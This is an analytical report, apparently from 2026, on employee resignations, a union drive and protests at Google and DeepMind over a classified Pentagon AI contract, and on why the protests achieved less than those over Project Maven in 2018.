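On 5 August Google announced that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years. He had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons and had backed Anthropic in court in March, but the reason he gave for leaving was a new company, not protest. According to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend*, he and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop to automate scientific research, with software that proposes experiments, runs them and learns from the results thousands of times over. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google is investing in the company, which suggests that he and Google parted on good terms.

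Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had now honoured his pledge, though he acknowledged that no public information connected the departure with the Pentagon. Both points can be true, but if Dean left for an unrelated reason, his exit is not evidence of his view of the deal, and Google had no reason to treat it as a protest.

Demis Hassabis stepped down as head of DeepMind on the same day to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google told reporters the two moves were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai presented the changes as a way to speed up work on AI while giving more attention to its long-term future.

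Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, had criticised the deal from the start. On 28 April he wrote on X that he felt "incredibly ashamed" and wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports. He called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026) implied in June that he had already left, but Turner described him as a current employee in July. Kirsch left in October.

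Sofia Liguori resigned the same month. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI that routes power through the electrical grid more efficiently. Her doubts began with Project Nimbus, a contract of about $1.2 billion for Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Biddle reports that she stopped working the day after news of the classified deal and used up her sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected their technology to have "a net positive impact on society". She objected to the race to build general-purpose AI as well as to the military contracts, so different terms with the Pentagon might not have persuaded her to stay.

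The BBC reported in October that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, according to EconoTimes. It is unclear how many of them objected to military work, because DeepMind was also losing people for other reasons. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini project, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that rivals were offering a lot of money, that colleagues were frustrated at falling behind, and that some wanted shares in a laboratory before it went public. A Google spokesperson said talent regularly moved between technology companies.

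### What changed at Google?

As far as is publicly known, Google did not adopt the review body Turner proposed. In October it said it already followed a "consistent process," which suggests that it saw no need for a new one.

In April, Google publicly stressed its pride in working with the military, while in October it stressed its checks and the channels for employees to raise concerns. This change in emphasis may only reflect the questions it was answering.

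In 2026 DeepMind moved its responsibility team, which deals with the ethics and risks of its AI, into global affairs, a department that handles government relations and public policy. The move bears on how Google reviews sensitive work, but nothing public links it to the classified deal or the protests. The team could now hear about government contracts earlier, but it could also find it harder to raise objections if it reports to managers who want good relations with the same governments.

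There is also little sign that the protests affected hiring. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google was giving some staff large bonuses to stay, but her article attributes these to the general loss of researchers and does not connect them with the protests. Candidates who decide not to apply because of the Pentagon rarely say so publicly, so the deal may have discouraged some without outsiders knowing.

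The resignations most clearly affected the lifetime ban on criticism. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google relaxed the ban in November, after Liguori had made her contract public and other researchers had asked to discuss the risks of AI openly. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company now intends to amend existing contracts too, and credits Liguori's campaign. Steinhorn sympathises with the staff, but the timing supports this account, since Google began to make concessions within weeks of the resignation.

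This concession was easier for Google to make than changing the deal, because it needed nobody else's consent and lost no revenue, and the clause was embarrassing to defend. But it may matter later, because researchers who can speak freely after leaving will be better able to tell the public about the next contract.

### The union at DeepMind

Other opponents of the deal stayed and tried to form a union. On 5 May DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. According to *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (AFP, 2026), the CWU said the staff wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported the same day that theirs would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory. The union drive had begun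 before the deal, in February 2025, when Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service. The two sides soon disagreed over which employees the unions would represent. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot whose result would bind the company.

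Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes both sides. John Chadfield of the CWU said that management had left the talks to its personnel department, which treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind spokesperson Tom Hewett said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to employees both for and against a union.

Google also agreed in November to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes the agreement to a new law giving unions a right to enter workplaces, so the agreement is not evidence that the protests had made management more accommodating.

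No ballot result was public by early December. The unions would represent 1,200 employees according to Steinhorn, or about 1,000 according to Bot Mutiny. The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology that lets armies automate killing. Google's lawyers reply that a union can negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay.

British law partly supports Google here. When the committee imposes recognition, an employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless it agrees to discuss more. The unions could therefore win the ballot and still have no legal way to make Google discuss the Pentagon deal, so they would have to use other pressure.

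Liguori thinks the workers have some leverage. She told Steinhorn that models such as Gemini need constant maintenance and that their makers "cannot afford strikes", though she did not think a strike was close. A British union can lawfully strike over its members' own terms of employment, but striking over their employer's choice of customers is legally much riskier. It would therefore be safer to strike for a personal right to refuse military work than for cancellation of the deal, but winning that right would achieve less, because Google could give the work to someone else.

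### Why did protest work in 2018 but not in 2026?

In 2018, within a few months of the first press reports about Project Maven, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. More than seven months after signing the classified deal, Google has made no similar promise. Employees and outside observers explain the difference in several ways, some more convincing than others.

**Rival suppliers.** Google can now point out that the Pentagon would have capable models whatever Google did, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others accepted similar terms. This was largely true in 2018 as well, when other companies continued the work on Project Maven after protests ended Google's part in it. Rivals matter more now because Google would lose more by withdrawing. The Maven contract was small, but AI for government has become a large market in which Google's competitors are already established.

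Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that cost-cutting across the industry had weakened employees' position, and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. The number of signatures fits her account. About 4,000 people signed the 2018 letter, when Alphabet had roughly 85,000 employees, or about one in 21. By early May 2026, about 1,000 had signed the letter against classified work, fewer than one in 150. Yet in July more than 4,500 Google workers signed a petition for protection against layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*. Many employees were evidently more worried about their jobs than about the Pentagon, or at least more willing to sign a petition about them.

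The explanation works less well for DeepMind. Its researchers are hard to replace, and Steinhorn writes that the London laboratory has had no layoffs in years. If fear of losing their jobs were the main obstacle, these employees should have had the most success, but they also failed.

Closing internal forums after Maven probably slowed the protest. But thousands of employees still found and signed the July petition, so closed forums can't be the main reason for the small number of signatures.

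The government's treatment of Anthropic probably did more than any layoff to make a refusal look dangerous. In 2018 a company that gave up a Pentagon contract lost the money and some goodwill. By April 2026 the government had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for insisting on limits. Google risked bad publicity and resignations if it signed the deal, but refusing could lose it public contracts.

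Even so, Google's leaders seem to have had motives other than fear. They had dropped the ban on weapons a year before the dispute over Anthropic, and in January they told DeepMind staff that the company was "leaning more" into national security. In 2026 the protesters were asking managers to give up work those managers had decided to seek, whereas in 2018 the managers had doubts of their own about being seen to build weapons.

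OpenAI's experience suggests that protest can still change a contract when customers take part. After OpenAI signed its classified deal in February, users boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Beatrice Nolan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The resulting changes were modest, but Google's employees got less. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the future of AI at Cambridge, told Nolan it was disappointing that Google's deal had attracted less public debate, although its terms appeared "strictly weaker". Google signed two months after OpenAI, when such deals were no longer new. It also earns most of its money from advertising, so a boycott of Gemini would have hurt it less.

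The earlier protests did affect the Pentagon. The New York Times reported on 18 March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. They grew more worried that Google might pull out again when Dean and other Google researchers backed Anthropic in court. Turner, who had recruited Dean and several of the other signatories, believes he made the Pentagon more hesitant.

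He may be right, but the hesitation did not last long, since Google and the Pentagon signed less than six weeks after the article appeared. The hesitation may even have worked against the protesters, because a supplier with a reputation for backing out has a reason to offer generous terms. Google accepted looser terms than OpenAI had, though no evidence shows that it did so for this reason.

### Is it better to stay or to leave?

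The main argument for staying, which Hassabis has made, is that insiders can influence decisions. He told his biographer that he had first wanted "trustless" safety arrangements, meaning ones that would work without anyone having to trust the people in charge. After failing to get DeepMind a more independent structure, he decided to build trust with Google's leaders instead and keep a seat "at the table" for when a safety issue came up.

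Turner thinks the classified deal refutes this. He argues that it was perhaps the clearest ethical test the Gemini project would ever face, and that the people at the table did not obtain a single binding limit. He replies "What steering?" to colleagues who want to stay and steer Google in a better direction.

Turner's criticism is strong but not conclusive, because outsiders know roughly what Google signed but not what it would have signed without Hassabis. Turner acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone contest after an ethics review also shows that people inside the company can sometimes stop a military project. The contest was easier for reviewers to judge because it had a stated military purpose. A contract for any lawful purpose gives them no specific use to object to, and nobody is likely to report specific uses once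 the models run on classified networks.

A second reason to stay is to keep doing good work. This was a serious consideration for Mayrhofer, whose team protected billions of phones. Liguori had a similar reason, since making power grids more efficient is the kind of project people cite when they defend AI. She came to think that such benefits belonged to "a fantasy world" and that the industry was racing to build something else. Her argument does not apply to Android, which already benefits its users.

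Employees may also fear that someone less careful will replace them. This concern is most serious for safety researchers such as Turner, because their departures could leave a laboratory with only people who don't object to its conduct. Liguori, who had taken part in the union drive, also gave up her vote in any union ballot by resigning. But if a colleague could easily do the same job, an employee has little influence to lose by leaving.

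Turner, by contrast, argues that people who have made a public pledge should leave when their company crosses the line they drew. A pledge is useful only if others believe it, he writes, and people who stay after such a deal show governments and employers that they will not act on their next promise either. The argument applies to the signatories of the 2018 pledge, but less to the thousands of employees who never promised anything.

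Leaving also lets people speak publicly. Turner's essay is the main source for what happened to the proposal he sent to Hassabis, and without Liguori the public would probably not know about the lifetime ban on criticism. Both had tried internal channels first. Kirsch criticised the deal for months without leaving, so resigning is not the only way to inform the public, but he took a risk that many of his colleagues avoided. For Mayrhofer, integrity was reason enough to resign, whether or not his leaving changed Google's policy.

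However, these resignations came too late to put pressure on Google. A threat to resign works best before the company has decided, when it can still keep the employee by giving way. Turner had understood this, and thought Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but could not easily do without ten of its leading researchers, or even without Dean alone.

He preferred to rely on one person because a group is easier to break up. Suppose ten senior researchers agree to leave if Google signs. The company could offer a few of them, say, $15 million each to stay. The others would not know who had accepted, so each would have less reason to give up a job for a threat that might already have failed. Turner concludes from the deal's weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave, but that is a guess, since Dean may have done so and failed.

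Mayrhofer had no such power over the Gemini project, and he announced his decision three weeks after the signing. But he readily admitted that he could afford to leave because he was a tenured professor. Most of his colleagues lack that security. A foreign engineer on the usual American work visa, for example, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. The small number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of how many employees opposed the deal.
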